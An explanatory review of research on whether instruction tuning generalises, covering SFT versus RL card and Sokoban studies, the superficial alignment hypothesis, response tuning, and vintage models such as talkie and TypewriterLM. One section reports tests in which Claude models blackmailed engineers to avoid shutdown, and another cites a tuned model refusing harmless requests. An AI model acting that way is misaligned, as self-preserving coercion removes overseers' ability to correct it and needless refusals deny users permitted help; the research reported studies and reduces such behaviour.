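*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) used a card game in which the model must combine the values of four cards, using each once, to make 24. In training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test, the prompt stated a new rule that they counted as 11, 12 and 13.

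Suppose the cards are an ace (1), a 3, a 6 and a king. Under the old rule, one solution is

$$10 \times 3 - 6 \times 1 = 24.$$

Under the new rule, the king is worth 13, so the same formula would give 33. A correct solution is now

$$(13 - 1) \times 6 \div 3 = 24.$$

A model that had learned to solve the game by reading the rule could adapt. One that had learned "king means 10" would fail.

Chu and colleagues took a Llama model that had already had some supervised tuning and gave it either more supervised tuning or reinforcement learning, with equal computation. Success under a rule not used in training fell from 11.5% to 3.4% with supervised tuning and rose to 15.0% with reinforcement learning. In a street-navigation task, the model trained with compass directions and was then tested with "left" and "right". The share of correct steps fell from 80.8% to 1.3% with supervised tuning and rose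 to 91.8% with reinforcement learning.

An error in the test prompts may have lowered both methods' scores on the card task. A sample prompt in the paper's appendix states the new rule near the top, but its instructions for the output format still say that face cards count as 10. If the real prompts had the same error, a model that used the old rule was following part of its instructions.

Chu and colleagues also tried more varied supervised examples, which included mistakes and corrections. Success under the new rule still fell, and they attributed this to "the fundamental nature of SFT training", meaning supervised tuning itself. But these examples varied the attempts at a solution and kept the old rule, so the model could still learn from them without using the line that stated the rule.

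*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) varied that line. It used both the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Models trained with the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right" failed every time when the prompt gave the moves other names, such as the numbers 1 to 4.

To find out why, the researchers left the new names in the prompt but scored the answers by the old ones. A Qwen model then succeeded 93% of the time. It was solving the puzzles as well as before and ignoring the new names. In another version of the training, every example used four random words for the moves and explained what they meant, so the model had to read the explanation. The researchers also tried examples with worked reasoning instead of bare answers. These are the Qwen model's results under new rules:

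| Training | Sokoban with numbered moves (%) | Cards with face values 11, 12 and 13 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts, answers only | 0 | 6 |
| Varied prompts, answers only | 89 | 7 |
| Fixed prompts, worked reasoning | 80 | 86 |
| Varied prompts, worked reasoning | 98 | 89 |
| Reinforcement learning | 69 | 80 |

The results support Lin and colleagues' view that unvaried prompts caused the failure in Sokoban, but not in Chu and colleagues' card rule. For the card rule, varied prompts made almost no difference, while worked reasoning raised success from 6% to 86%. The remaining difficulty may have been the arithmetic. Varied prompts raised success from about 24% to 70% when face cards counted as 5 or 7, but success stayed below 10% when they counted as 12. With values above 10, the model had to follow a new rule and also use numbers that had never occurred in its training games.

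The worked reasoning used for supervised tuning came from another Qwen model that the researchers had trained on the same games by reinforcement learning, keeping only its correct solutions, so the study also doesn't show that supervised tuning can do without reinforcement learning. One comparison was somewhat unfair to reinforcement learning, because a Llama model trained that way solved only 43% of Sokoban puzzles even with the original names.

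Chu and colleagues' evidence shows that a model tuned on an instruction that never varies may ignore a new version of it, even if the new version is in plain English and the model has the skill to follow it. The same could happen with prompt styles if every tuning example uses the same layout and the model learns to rely on it. The evidence doesn't establish that supervised tuning always memorises.

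### Does conduct carry over as skills do?

Developers also use tuning to teach conduct, such as honesty or respect for human oversight. They can't include every situation where that conduct might matter, so, as with skills, they need the tuning to carry over to the rest.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had tested models in fictional ethical dilemmas, where some blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would prevent this without closely resembling the test. In one set of training examples, the model advises a user who faces a dilemma, whereas in the test the model faces the dilemma itself and has to act. Training on these examples still reduced the misbehaviour of older Claude models on the test to about zero. Training on situations like those in the test also improved the test score,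 but not the results of separate audits.

Examples that included reasoning seem to have carried over better, as they did in the card game. According to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, training on good responses alone cut the rate of blackmail in one test from 22% to 15%, and adding ethical reasoning to the same responses cut it to 3%. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the test, while Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of cases.

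A perfect score on one type of fictional dilemma is limited evidence of how a model will behave in other situations. For example, a model trained to refuse certain requests doesn't always refuse them when they are written in an unfamiliar format.

How behavior carries over also depends on what a model learned before tuning. Between pretraining and tuning, Li, Wichers and colleagues (*Model Spec Midtraining*, 2026) trained models on documents about a "Model Spec", a statement of how a model should behave. Two models given identical tuning could then adopt different values, depending on which statement the earlier documents had discussed.

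## Is the ability to respond learned in tuning or already in the base model?

Tuned models often respond well to requests that are very different from their tuning examples. One explanation is that the base model has already learned how to respond, and tuning only makes it do so. For plain English requests, much of the evidence supports this, although tuning can also teach skills and facts. The explanation is less plausible for a prompt style absent from pretraining, because the base model would have had no practice with that style.

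### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The best-known version of this explanation is the superficial alignment hypothesis, from *LIMA* (2023). It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning mainly teaches it which kind of text to produce for users. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes the experiment behind it, in which researchers tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen pairs of prompts and responses. According to *OpenScholar* (2024), people rated the tuned model's responses as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases.

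*LIMA* acknowledges that its model was less robust than commercial ones, and that an adversarial prompt or an unlucky sample often led to a weak response. The small number of examples is also only indirect evidence for the hypothesis, because a thousand varied pairs might be enough to teach a model to answer requests even if it hadn't learned to in pretraining. Later studies therefore removed more from the tuning data.

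### Tuning on responses alone

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) deleted the instructions from LIMA's data, leaving only the chat markers and the response in each training example. In this method, which they call response tuning, the model learns what good responses look like but never sees the instructions they answer.

"Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning" tests response tuning, which trains a model on responses without their instructions, on two base models, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B. A judge model compared their outputs with those of the same base models after ordinary instruction tuning on the same data, so a win rate of 50% would mean equal quality. Response-tuned Llama-2-7B won 43.3% of comparisons and response-tuned OLMo-7B won 43.7%, while the untuned base models won 2.4% and 4.7%, respectively.

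The words "user" and "assistant" in the chat markers might have helped, but the Llama model still won 41.8% of the time when the markers contained only the letters A and B. Some responses might also have revealed their instructions by restating them. GPT-4 flagged 99 of the 1,030 responses for this, and rewriting them made almost no difference to the OLMo model's win rate.

An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, tested the same idea on four newer base models and three tuning datasets. Three students rated responses to 805 instructions and judged 81% to 97% of the response-tuned models' answers acceptable, depending on the model and dataset, compared with 86% to 99% after ordinary tuning and 1% to 6% with no tuning. Ordinary tuning did slightly better, partly because those models more often chose a format that suited the request.

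Even tuning on news articles helped to some extent. An and colleagues tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 news passages that GPT-4o had rewritten in a friendly, conversational tone. GPT-4 rated the tuned model's answers 3.24 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.12 for the untuned model and 3.70 for the model tuned on LIMA's responses.

Untuned models given a few sample responses in the prompt scored about as well as when the prompt also included the instructions those responses answered.

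### How a base model can prefer the right answer and not give it

Base models rarely respond to instructions, even if they can already match responses to them. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that a base model gives the right response a higher probability than other responses, but gives an even higher probability to text that isn't a response.

To test this, they drew two instruction-response pairs at random from Alpaca, a larger tuning dataset. They then checked whether the model gave the first instruction's own response a higher probability than the second's:

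$$p(\text{response}_1 \mid \text{instruction}_1) > p(\text{response}_2 \mid \text{instruction}_1)$$

In a test of matching responses to instructions, where guessing would succeed half the time, the Llama base model succeeded 80.4% of the time and its instruction-tuned version 77.4%. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. Tuning improved neither model's score. The test may understate the models' ability to match responses to instructions, because it compares the probabilities of whole responses, which favors short responses over long ones.

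An example with invented numbers shows how response tuning could then work. Suppose a base model reads *What is the capital of Peru?* and can continue in the ways below. Tuning makes every response-like text 100 times as likely relative to other text, whatever the prompt. Dividing each resulting value by their total makes the probabilities add up to 1 again.

| Continuation | Base probability | After multiplying | New probability |
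|---|---|---|---|
| More questions about capitals | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.283 |
| "The capital of Peru is Lima." | 0.020 | 2.000 | 0.629 |
| "Photosynthesis takes place in leaves." | 0.002 | 0.200 | 0.063 |
| Other text | 0.078 | 0.078 | 0.025 |
| Total | 1.000 | 3.178 | 1.000 |

The model now usually gives the right answer, although the change contained no information about Peru. Before tuning, the right answer was ten times as likely as the sentence about photosynthesis, and it still is. Real tuning doesn't multiply everything by the same factor, but the example shows why a model might not need to see any instructions during tuning to learn to respond to them.

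### Poems, recipes and three rules

If tuning mainly taught what good responses look like, training on the wrong kind of response should fail. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by tuning each model on one narrow task. For example, one dataset had 571 requests for a poem with a given title, each followed by the poem. Another had the ratings of two chess players, followed by the moves of a game between them. The table shows how often the resulting models beat an ordinarily tuned model on general requests.

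| Tuning data | Llama-2-7B (%) | OLMo-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Python programs | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| School maths problems | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Poems | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Recipes | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Chess games | 2.1 | 6.3 |

All the datasets except chess made the models much better at responding to general requests, though none did as well as response tuning on LIMA's varied data. When asked how US states got their names, the recipe-tuned model gave a fairly coherent answer that began with a hyphen, like the ingredient lists in its training data. The chess-tuned model responded to almost everything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is partly because chess games start in so few ways.

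The maths-tuned model used the full format of its training data only for requests that resembled maths problems. It answered other requests in ordinary prose, but many of these answers ended with four hash signs and a number, like the maths solutions it was trained on.

Hewitt and colleagues then did without training altogether. They wrote rules that give each possible next token $w$ a score $r(w, x)$, where $x$ is the text so far, and combined the scores with the base model's probabilities:

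$$p_{\text{new}}(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\, e^{r(w,x)}}{Z(x)}$$

Here, $Z(x)$ is the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A score of 1 multiplies a token's weight by about 2.7, and a score of −5 divides it by about 150. There were three rules:

- The score of the token that ends the response rises steadily with length. After 100 tokens it is 6, which multiplies the token's weight by about 400.
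- Fifteen tokens get a fixed score. "I", "should" and "What" become less likely, as do the symbols in the chat markers. Exclamation marks, new lines and the symbols for lists and headings become more likely.
- Every token already used gets a score of −1.5, which discourages repetition.

With these rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of comparisons with the ordinarily tuned model, about as many as with the best narrow tuning. Removing any one rule lowered the win rate to between 10.4% and 16.3%. None of the rules depends on what the instruction means. Some directly counter the base model's failures. For example, lowering the probability of "What" makes the model less likely to add another question.

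The researchers adjusted the scores by hand using a set of practice instructions, so the rules contain some human knowledge of how base models fail. The answers were also often weak, and Hewitt and colleagues consider only one of three shown in the paper really good. Simple changes can make a base model respond, but they do less to improve the quality of its answers.

### Refusing without having seen the requests

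Refusals are a harder test of response tuning, because the model has to recognise which requests to refuse. An and colleagues added 500 refusals to 1,000 ordinary responses. Each refusal explained why the model wouldn't help, for example because the request involved a crime, but the training data didn't include the request. The table shows how often models then refused unsafe requests, averaged over four test sets. Alpaca and LIMA are the sources of the ordinary responses.

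| Base model | Alpaca, with requests (%) | Alpaca, responses only (%) | LIMA, with requests (%) | LIMA, responses only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 92 | 88 | 80 | 72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91 | 62 | 77 | 85 |
| Mistral-7B | 89 | 49 | 69 | 41 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 90 | 45 | 69 | 35 |

An and colleagues conclude that response-tuned models can recognise and reject unsafe requests almost as often as ordinarily tuned models. This is true of Gemma-2-9B, but Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B refused far less often when they were tuned without seeing the requests. The researchers note that the gap largely disappears in the larger Gemma model, but size can't be the whole explanation, since Mistral-7B is nearly as large as Llama-3.1-8B and did much worse.

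In one case, the Llama model refused more often after response tuning than after ordinary tuning. But it also refused more harmless requests that resembled unsafe ones (29% compared with 13%), so part of its higher score may come from refusing less selectively. Pairing requests with responses therefore seems to matter more for deciding when to refuse than for ordinary helpfulness.

### Do tuned models share their base models' limits?

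Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, asked whether tuning lets models solve tasks that their base models can't. They tuned 90 models themselves, so that they knew what was in the tuning data. In the main experiment, they tuned Llama-2-13B on 20,000 examples from 37 of the tasks used for FLAN. They then compared it with the base model on 21 tasks. The base model got a few solved examples before each question. These are four of the results:

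| Task | In the tuning data? | Chance (%) | Base, no examples (%) | Base, solved examples (%) | Tuned, no examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | No | – | 0.7 | 58.2 | 51.0 |
| Social reasoning | No | 33 | 36.9 | 63.7 | 61.1 |
| Tracking seven shuffled objects | No | 14 | 14.6 | 14.0 | 13.2 |
| Inference between sentences (SNLI) | Yes | 33 | 33.9 | 37.0 | 80.7 |

In maths and social reasoning, tuning had about the same effect as a few solved examples. Neither method helped on the object-tracking task. Bigoulaeva and colleagues report that the two models' scores are significantly correlated across tasks. For the 21 average scores of Llama-2-13B, the Spearman correlation is about 0.68, where 1 would mean that the tasks fall in the same order from worst to best for both models.

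They conclude that pretraining data limits tuned models just as it limits base models. The correlation alone can't establish this, because some tasks are hard for almost any model, and the scores mix several measures, some of which tend to give lower numbers. The SNLI result also doesn't fit this conclusion well. The base model was close to chance even with solved examples, but tuning on the task raised its score to 80.7%.

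One of their additional tests is closer to an unfamiliar prompt style. They translated the social reasoning prompt into Scottish Gaelic, which is probably rare in pretraining text. The tuned model's accuracy fell from 61.1% to 33.6%, and the base model's accuracy with solved examples fell from 63.7% to 34.4%. Both Gaelic scores are about what guessing would produce, so tuning on other tasks hadn't made the model any better than its base version at handling the change. But the models could have failed partly because they know little Gaelic, and not just because the question was put in an unfamiliar way.

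### What tuning adds

If tuning taught only style, a model's accuracy should stop improving after a small number of examples. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that it doesn't. They tuned Llama and Mistral models on growing amounts of data for maths, coding, instruction following and questions that need several steps. Accuracy $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ according to a power law:

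$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

The constant $b$ depends on the model and task. If $b$ were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6.

Sorting the models' mistakes by type showed that formatting errors had mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, as the superficial alignment hypothesis would predict, but reasoning errors kept falling as the number of examples grew. The models might still have been learning to apply reasoning skills they already had.

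Raghavendra and colleagues also tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's data and another on 1,000 school maths problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the maths copy 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their solutions using the judging prompt from the original LIMA study, it chose the LIMA copy's 84.4% of the time and the maths copy's 0.24%, mostly because the LIMA copy wrote in a chatty style.

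This is a problem for much of the evidence on response tuning, because Hewitt and colleagues relied on a judge model's preferences. An and colleagues also used benchmarks with known answers. Llama-3.1-8B, tuned on Alpaca, averaged 54.1% on six of these after response tuning and 56.2% after ordinary tuning. The gap was wider on school maths, where it scored 43.6% and 51.0%. The untuned model averaged 59.9% on the six benchmarks, so the model's knowledge didn't come from tuning.

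Tuning can also teach facts. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events that happened after Llama-3-8B's pretraining data ended. They tuned models on a direct question about each event, such as which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and tested them on harder ones, such as who that artist's father is. The base model's accuracy on the harder questions rose from 12% to 37%. The accuracy of a copy already tuned on multi-step questions rose from 27% to 55%. These gains contradict the strictest version of the hypothesis, in which all knowledge comes from pretraining.

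Whether tuning is superficial also depends on what "superficial" means. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) counted a change as superficial if it affected only the model's final layer, which turns its internal calculations into token probabilities. The study found that such changes were enough to make a base model's responses safe and non-toxic, but not to match a fully tuned model on maths or truthfulness.

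Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, reject that restriction and instead measure how much information it takes to adapt a model. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

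This is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target score when it can use the model. The program can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights, but the model itself doesn't count towards its length. The hypothesis is then that a pretrained model greatly shortens the program needed for many tasks. Nobody can calculate the exact minimum, so the researchers searched for short programs that worked.

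A program of 4,358 bits raised the accuracy of Olmo 3 with 32 billion parameters on school maths to 72.2%. Without a program, none of the three base models that Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested scored above 29.6%. They take this as support for the hypothesis. They reply to Raghavendra and colleagues that a small change can bring good performance even if the best possible performance needs a much larger one.

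They also compared models before and after post-training. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model needed a program of about 625 kilobytes to reach its best maths score. After post-training, programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes hardly helped. Post-training therefore made the ability much easier to use. It also raised the best score the models could reach, which for another model, SmolLM3, rose from 58.4% to 82.8%. But the post-training data for both models included the training questions from the same maths benchmark, which could explain part of these changes.

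### Tuning as task inference

Another way to think about tuning is that it changes which task the model takes a prompt to be. Bigoulaeva and colleagues discuss research suggesting that solved examples in a prompt mainly help a base model identify a task it already knows. Tuning might have a similar but lasting effect. In a simple version of this idea, the probability of a continuation $y$ to a prompt $x$ is a sum over possible tasks $t$:

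$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_t p(t \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, t)$$

Given a list of questions, a model might write the next question or answer the last one. Tuning could make the model respond by making it more likely to answer, even if its answers got no better.

This would explain why the maths-tuned model used its new format mostly for maths problems, since other requests contained little evidence of that task. Hewitt and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and Bigoulaeva and colleagues also cite work suggesting that models can use solved examples to do tasks absent from pretraining. If so, learning from examples involves more than selecting a task learned in pretraining.

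### Prompt styles absent from pretraining

The experiments with poems and recipes, like the held-out tasks for FLAN and T0, show that the effects of tuning extend beyond the tuning data, but not that they extend beyond the pretraining data. Hewitt and colleagues point out that recipes are new to a model tuned on poems but common in pretraining text. Their OLMo model had no instruction data deliberately added to its pretraining, but it could still have learned from ordinary questions and answers. An and colleagues suggest that base models learn how instructions and responses go together from threads on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, but there are no such threads for an invented notation.

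An and colleagues' experiment includes one small change of style. They left the marker that opens the user's turn out of the tuning data, then used it in every test prompt. They argue that the base models' pretraining text didn't meaningfully include the chat format either, since the untuned models couldn't respond properly to it. The response-tuned models responded well to prompts with the new marker, but the requests after it were in plain English, so the models could have done this without using the marker.

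A base model may not correctly interpret a request in an invented notation, and tuning can make it answer without fixing this. Suppose that after *Peru ∴ capital ⇒ ▢*, a base model gives a probability of 0.900 to more lines in the same notation, 0.010 to "Lima", 0.015 to "Cusco" and 0.075 to other text. If tuning again makes both answers 100 times as likely relative to everything else, the model will answer about 72% of the time. But it will answer "Cusco" 43% of the time and "Lima" only 29%, because the base model already gave the wrong answer a higher probability.

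Researchers could check this by repeating Hewitt and colleagues' ranking test with the instructions rewritten in a new notation. If a base model still preferred the right response about as often as in plain English, a general shift towards responding might be enough. If its success rate fell to chance (50%), tuning would have to teach the notation itself.

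## What happens when a model pretrained without chats is tuned to converse?

Vintage models come closest to a clean test of whether tuning can teach a prompt style that pretraining lacked. Their pretraining text predates both chatbots and the web forums where a modern base model could have learned to answer questions. Two vintage models from 2026 learned to hold a conversation after tuning, though neither follows detailed instructions well. The test isn't fully clean, because old books contain plenty of questions with answers and modern models helped tune both vintage models.

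*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that asking a modern model to pretend that the year is 1930 doesn't reliably remove what it has learned about later years. Prompting would be much cheaper than pretraining a model without chats, but it wouldn't remove a modern model's familiarity with them either.

### Tuning talkie on old manuals

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model they pretrained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. The text came from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. They chose that cutoff because earlier works are out of copyright in the United States.

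Ready-made tuning data would have taught talkie modern facts and a modern idea of how a chat assistant behaves, so the researchers made their own. They produced pairs of instructions and responses from old books with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias. They then tuned the base model on these pairs in a simple chat format.

The researchers then used preference optimisation. They generated new prompts, such as requests to summarise a document, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge talkie's responses. On prompts kept out of training, the judge's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, the researchers had talkie chat with Claude Opus 4.6 and tuned talkie on a selection of the conversations.

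The rise from 2.0 to 3.4 began after talkie had been tuned on old manuals, so it doesn't compare a tuned model with an untuned one. It suggests that the manuals alone left talkie fairly poor at following instructions, and that much of the improvement depended on a modern model's judgments. Since the same judge guided the training and gave the ratings, part of the rise may also reflect talkie learning to give answers that this judge rates highly. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters came out of this stage "speaking in listicles", a habit it probably didn't learn from the old manuals.

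### TypewriterLM and its borrowed words

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tried to keep all modern influence out of the responses. They pretrained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, going through the text about two and a half times.

For tuning, they built each response $y$ from a passage $p$ in an old source, under this rule:

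$$\text{words}(y) \subseteq V(p) \cup A$$

Here, $V(p)$ is the set of words in the passage and $A$ is a short list of function words, such as "the" and "this". If a passage says that Pizarro founded Lima in 1535, the response "Pizarro founded Lima" would pass, but "The conquistador Pizarro founded Lima" would fail unless the passage also contained "conquistador". A program discarded every response that broke the rule, allowing for scanning errors and small changes in word form.

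The researchers tuned two versions. The small one used 1,030 examples, about as many as LIMA. Of these, 1,000 were single exchanges with instructions written by Claude Opus, and 30 were longer dialogues. Half of the longer dialogues came from catechisms and literary dialogues, by Lucian, Dickens and others, and half came from British parliamentary debates, with the original speeches as the assistant's replies.

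For the large version, Luo and colleagues trained the vintage base model itself to write an instruction for a given response. A judge model then filtered the results, leaving 287,860 instruction-response pairs.

The researchers tuned TypewriterLM with ChatML, the chat format that OpenAI published in 2023. The format was new to the base model, so they had to train its token embeddings to accommodate the ChatML markers. But the words in the responses, and most of the ideas, could have appeared many times in its pretraining data.

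### What the models could recall

Luo and colleagues tested both vintage models, before and after tuning, on historical events from Wikipedia's timelines. Each question began "Do you know about the following event", described the event, and asked the model to explain it and give the year. Under the strict criterion, an answer needed the right year and a correct detail that wasn't in the question. Under the relaxed criterion, the detail was enough. These are the results for events before each model's cutoff:

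| Model | Events | Strict (%) | Relaxed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, base | 719 | 2.9 | 8.8 |
| talkie, tuned | 719 | 34.5 | 53.3 |
| TypewriterLM, base | 576 | 0.9 | 6.1 |
| TypewriterLM, 1,030 examples | 576 | 3.6 | 20.5 |
| TypewriterLM, 287,860 examples | 576 | 6.2 | 20.3 |

Talkie's strict score rose about twelvefold. TypewriterLM's also rose several times, but from a very low starting point. Its percentages correspond to about 5 events before tuning, 21 with the small tuning set and 36 with the large one.

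A low score before tuning doesn't show that the base model lacked the facts, because it may not have answered at all. But a higher score after tuning could mean that tuning added facts, particularly for talkie, whose tuning data came partly from encyclopedias.

The small version of TypewriterLM probably did not improve by learning new facts during tuning. Its relaxed score rose by about 83 events, and 1,030 examples taken from assorted old texts are unlikely to have covered that many of the events in the test. Some of the gain may come from lucky guesses, since a fluent answer about a battle or a treaty has a fair chance of including one correct detail. The large tuning set improved only the strict score, so the larger version may simply have become better at giving the year.

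An independent test of talkie also suggests that tuning added little knowledge. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 866 questions, nearly all with answers from texts published between 1831 and 1930. Each question sets a context, such as an American encyclopedia of 1897, and asks for an answer that would fit it. The researchers scored the models' written answers and separately checked whether the models gave the right answer a higher probability than several wrong ones. Some of the knowledge questions below require inference or an admission that the answer wasn't known at the time.

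| Test | talkie, base (%) | talkie, tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, written answers | 20.3 | 22.6 |
| Knowledge, ranking by probability | 44.0 | 25.1 |
| Period passages and dialogue, written | 12.6 | 32.9 |
| Period passages and dialogue, ranking by probability | 24.9 | 23.8 |

Tuning greatly improved talkie's passages, which scored higher than GPT-4o's (26.0%). Before tuning, talkie's answers sounded on average about 30 years too modern for the requested date. Afterwards the gap was about 13 years, so the tuned model was apparently making more use of the context in the prompt.

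After tuning, talkie's written knowledge scores hardly changed, but its ranking of the right answers became much worse. It did not do much better than guessing, which would succeed about 13% to 25% of the time with one right answer and three to seven wrong ones per question. It probably hadn't forgotten the facts, since it still wrote correct answers about as often as before. Tuning may instead have lowered the probability talkie gives to answers phrased like terse lines from a reference book, even when they are correct.

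It's harder to explain why tuning raised talkie's recall of events so much but its written knowledge score in *Chronologic* so little. The base model already answered a fifth of the *Chronologic* knowledge questions acceptably, so it could evidently handle those prompts. The event questions are more conversational, so the base model may have handled them worse. If so, most of talkie's gain on events came from learning to respond to that kind of prompt.

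### How well they follow instructions

Luo and colleagues also tested the tuned models on requests unrelated to history. They kept the 376 AlpacaEval prompts that someone could plausibly answer from historical text. A judge model then compared TypewriterLM's responses with those of GPT-1900, a vintage model with 3.29 billion parameters whose developer had tuned it on responses written freely by modern models. The small version of TypewriterLM won 46.5% of comparisons and the large version won 42.0%.

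Luo and colleagues conclude that tuning on historical responses can preserve the ability to follow instructions. The result is compatible with that, but TypewriterLM lost slightly more often than it won, despite having more than twice as many parameters as GPT-1900. The restriction on words may therefore have weakened the model, and its extra size may have partly made up for this.

The researchers kept 263 of IFEval's 541 prompts. Talkie met 22.6% of the individual requirements in them, and GPT-1900 met 15.4%. Neither version of TypewriterLM differed significantly from GPT-1900. The small version did significantly worse than talkie on all four of the test's measures, while the large version differed significantly from talkie on only one. Many modern models score above 80% on the full test, so the vintage models learned to answer requests long before they learned to meet detailed requirements.

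Neither comparison included an untuned vintage model, so they show how good the tuned models are, not how much tuning improved them.

There is little evidence on whether tuning made the models overconfident. The closest evidence is the Brier score that Underwood and colleagues calculated from the probabilities talkie gave to right and wrong answers. It was 0.157 before tuning and 0.159 afterwards, where lower is better. But the score combines accuracy with calibration, so this small change doesn't show whether talkie became overconfident.

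In the event questions, the model was asked whether it knew about the event, so it could answer "no". But the scoring counted both "no" and a confident invention as wrong.

### Old prose and new code

Vintage models also let researchers separate a prompt's style from its subject. Luo and colleagues did this with HellaSwag's unfinished passages. They kept 5,362 on fairly timeless subjects, such as cooking and fishing, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite them as if they were set before 1800. "Baking cookies", for example, could become "baking biscuits at the hearth". They then tested untuned base models on the resulting 2,048 passages.

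| Base model | Timeless subjects, modern prose (%) | Rewritten in old prose (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 66.2 | 54.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48.2 | 41.2 |
| talkie | 51.2 | 52.3 |
| TypewriterLM | 36.2 | 40.0 |
| GPT-1900 | 32.3 | 36.0 |

The two modern models lost 7 and 12 points, while TypewriterLM and GPT-1900 gained about 4. Talkie's gain was too small to be significant. Familiarity with the prose style explains this pattern better than harder questions would, since harder questions would have lowered all the scores. The two columns cover different numbers of passages, but the differences remained when the researchers compared each rewritten passage with its own original.

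Part of the vintage models' weakness on modern tests therefore comes from how people now write. The effect is fairly modest, though, and old prose is only mildly new to a modern model, because it arranges familiar words differently and the model was probably trained on at least some of it.

Program code is a much bigger change of style for a model whose training text ends in 1930. Levine and colleagues showed vintage models several functions in Python, a programming language from 1991, and then asked them to write a new one. With 100 attempts at each problem, the models solved far fewer problems than models trained on the web, although their results improved slowly with larger training runs.

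Every correct solution was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and the task was to decode it. The model copied the function and changed a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that the model understood inverse functions, but it had 100 attempts, so the edit might also have been luck.

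In that experiment, the models learned only from examples in the prompt. In *talkie-1930-coder*, the developer ricdomolm later tuned talkie's base model on 100,000 transcripts of a software agent at work, a format that could not have existed in 1930. The tuned model fixed an average of 20 out of 446 problems in SWE-bench, a test based on real faults in software projects.

The developer gave the same tuning to talkie's "modern twin". According to its model page, talkie-lm's *talkie-web-13b-base*, the twin has the same architecture as talkie but was trained on 260 billion tokens from the web. The twin fixed about 26 of the 446 problems.

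Tuning can evidently teach a model to work in a format absent from its pretraining, and the web-trained twin had only a small advantage. But both models failed about 95% of the tasks, and a test that is too hard for both can hide a large difference between them. The tuning dataset was also very large for instruction tuning, with transcripts tens of thousands of tokens long, and it was full of code. It therefore taught a new subject along with the new format, much as further pretraining would.

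### Catechisms, leaks and modern helpers

The most serious objection to using vintage models as a test is that their pretraining text contains questions and answers, such as those in catechisms. TypewriterLM's corpus also includes parliamentary debates, criminal trial records from London's Old Bailey, and a small collection of dialogues. Its base model could have learned from these that an answer tends to follow a question. If so, tuning mostly brought out an ability the model already had, as Hewitt and colleagues suggest it does in modern models.

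The old text can't fully explain how the tuned model converses, because it contained no chat markers and no assistant that would summarise any document on request. A model can learn to converse without having read chats or web forums, but it is unclear whether it could do so without having read any dialogue. To find out, researchers would have to remove the catechisms, trials and interviews from an old corpus, pretrain a model on the rest, and tune it in the same way.

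Some modern text also leaked into the training data. The 7-billion-parameter version of talkie could identify Roosevelt as president in 1936 and name New Deal laws, and the larger version can produce facts about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to journals and official series that libraries catalogue under the year they began. For instance, an early version of the model could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because a later volume of a congressional journal had entered the corpus under the date 1789.

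Such errors are hard to catch. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) audited a corpus of Polish text up to 1918 and found 13 scans from library lending collections that hold modern editions. None of them could be identified from the catalogue's date field. Kocur estimated that post-1918 text from one of the two sources still made up 0.04% to 0.38% of the corpus after cleaning.

Leaks of this size matter much less here than in a test of whether a 1913 model can predict the First World War, because a stray volume of congressional records teaches a model about the Civil Rights Act but nothing about chatbots. After tuning, the models correctly described fewer than 1% of the events after their cutoffs.

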